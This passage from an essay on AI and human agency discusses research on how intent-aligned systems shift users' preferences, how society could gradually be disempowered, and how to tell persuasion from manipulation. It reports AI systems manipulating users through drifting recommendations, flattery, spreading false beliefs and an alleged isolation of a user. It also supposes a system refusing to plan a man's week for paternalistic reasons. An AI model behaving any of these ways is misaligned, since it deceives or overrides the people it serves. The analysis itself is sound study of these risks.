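The danger could remain even if every system faithfully served its own user. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that intent alignment isn't enough for safety because it treats human intentions as fixed and outside the system's influence. People form their intentions partly in response to what happens to them, including what an AI system recommends. A system that tries to satisfy people's preferences can therefore succeed by changing the world to match them or by shifting them toward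 what it can easily provide.

Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk music equally, and each recommendation moves her taste one percentage point towards whatever she has just heard. If the first recommendation is jazz and the system then always plays her current favourite, after 40 recommendations she will favour jazz 90 to 10. Every recommendation after the first matched her preference, and the system never deceived her. In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, a system could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them.

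Mitelut and colleagues argue that people's wish to control their lives can weaken like any other, so a system that understands their intentions may not always protect that control. They say designers should have a separate goal of preserving human agency, meaning people's power to control their present and future goals.

Their argument is strongest for systems that learn from people's reactions over a long time. A system that carries out one request and keeps no memory of the user has much less opportunity to change what she wants. The proposed remedy is also awkward, because Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems, not people, must increasingly judge whether someone is losing agency. A system that refuses to plan a man's week because he has become too dependent on it may be right, but it takes a decision about his life away from him. The researchers also suggest limiting how much a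 system may influence its user's values, which seems less intrusive but would require a way to measure that influence.

Sharma and colleagues summarise a related argument about whole societies, which Kulveit and colleagues made in 2025. As AI becomes better at paid work and at producing culture, competition pushes people out of the roles through which they influence the economy and public life. The less the economy and public institutions depend on people, the less able people are to keep them in line with human values. For example, a government funded mainly by income tax has a financial reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from companies whose AI did the work, that reason would weaken, even if no official wished anyone harm.

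Hoffman's claim that AI increases agency could then be true of each user even if people collectively lost influence. Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly approve what the AI drafts, a growing share of important work may reflect values that nobody on the team chose.

A survey of individual conversations can't test this prediction. It may also understate the role of politics, since retired people do little paid work but still have a great deal of influence through their votes. But votes take effect through officials, soldiers and journalists, and would count for less if AI systems loyal to someone other than the voters did those jobs.

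### Why a changed mind may be a good thing

Teachers, doctors and friends all change what people want, and most people are better off for it. A chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would be useless to a patient who wanted to know whether to have an operation. Sharma and colleagues allow for this by defining disempowerment by whether a person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their values. On that definition, deferring to an expert or losing a skill such as navigating by the stars isn't disempowering in itself.

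People may also be glad that a chatbot changed what they want. Someone who starts exercising because a chatbot nagged him may be grateful a year later, and it would be odd to tell him that his real self was the one who didn't exercise. But gratitude alone isn't enough to judge the change by. Most users in the Claude study who had acted on a false belief showed no regret, because they still held it.

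AI can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for resisting argument, and one in which a chatbot persuaded people to adopt them. In their own study, some AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders did, and others were far less accurate. The same ability can therefore leave people better or worse informed. Listeners can't easily tell which is happening, so the outcome depends heavily on the people who build and instruct the system.

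### Telling help from manipulation

To judge whether an influence is manipulative, it is more useful to ask whether it would survive the person learning how it worked than how much it changed their mind. A good doctor may change a patient's mind completely, but she can say, "I showed you the scan because I thought it would convince you," and the patient will probably remain convinced. If a fundraiser admitted making up a figure for the same reason, it would stop persuading the donor. Flattery also fails this test, because a user who learned that the model praises nearly every business plan would stop caring that it had praised his. By this test, an influence can be manipulative even if no one meant it to be, which matters because OpenAI never set out to produce the April model.

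An honest adviser who is trying to help would also recommend something else if the facts were different, whereas a system instructed to raise money for a charity will argue for it regardless. People can take this into account when a canvasser wears the charity's badge, so an AI system that argues for one side should disclose that it is doing so and who is paying.

An adviser should also leave people free to get a second opinion. A chatbot that tells a lonely user to ring his sister gives him a chance to find out whether the chatbot is wrong. This is one reason the isolation the Raines allege is so serious, if it happened.

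Developers can test for some of this cheaply. They can describe the same quarrel to a model twice, once as the wife and once as the husband, and see whether it tells each that they are right. They can have people fact-check a sample of the model's claims, since users can't be relied on to notice the false ones. They can also ask users a month later whether they stand by what they did. This is close to measuring long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI has promised to do, and it should catch the regretted message to an ex-partner. It won't catch false beliefs that users still hold, so developers would need the fact-checking as well.
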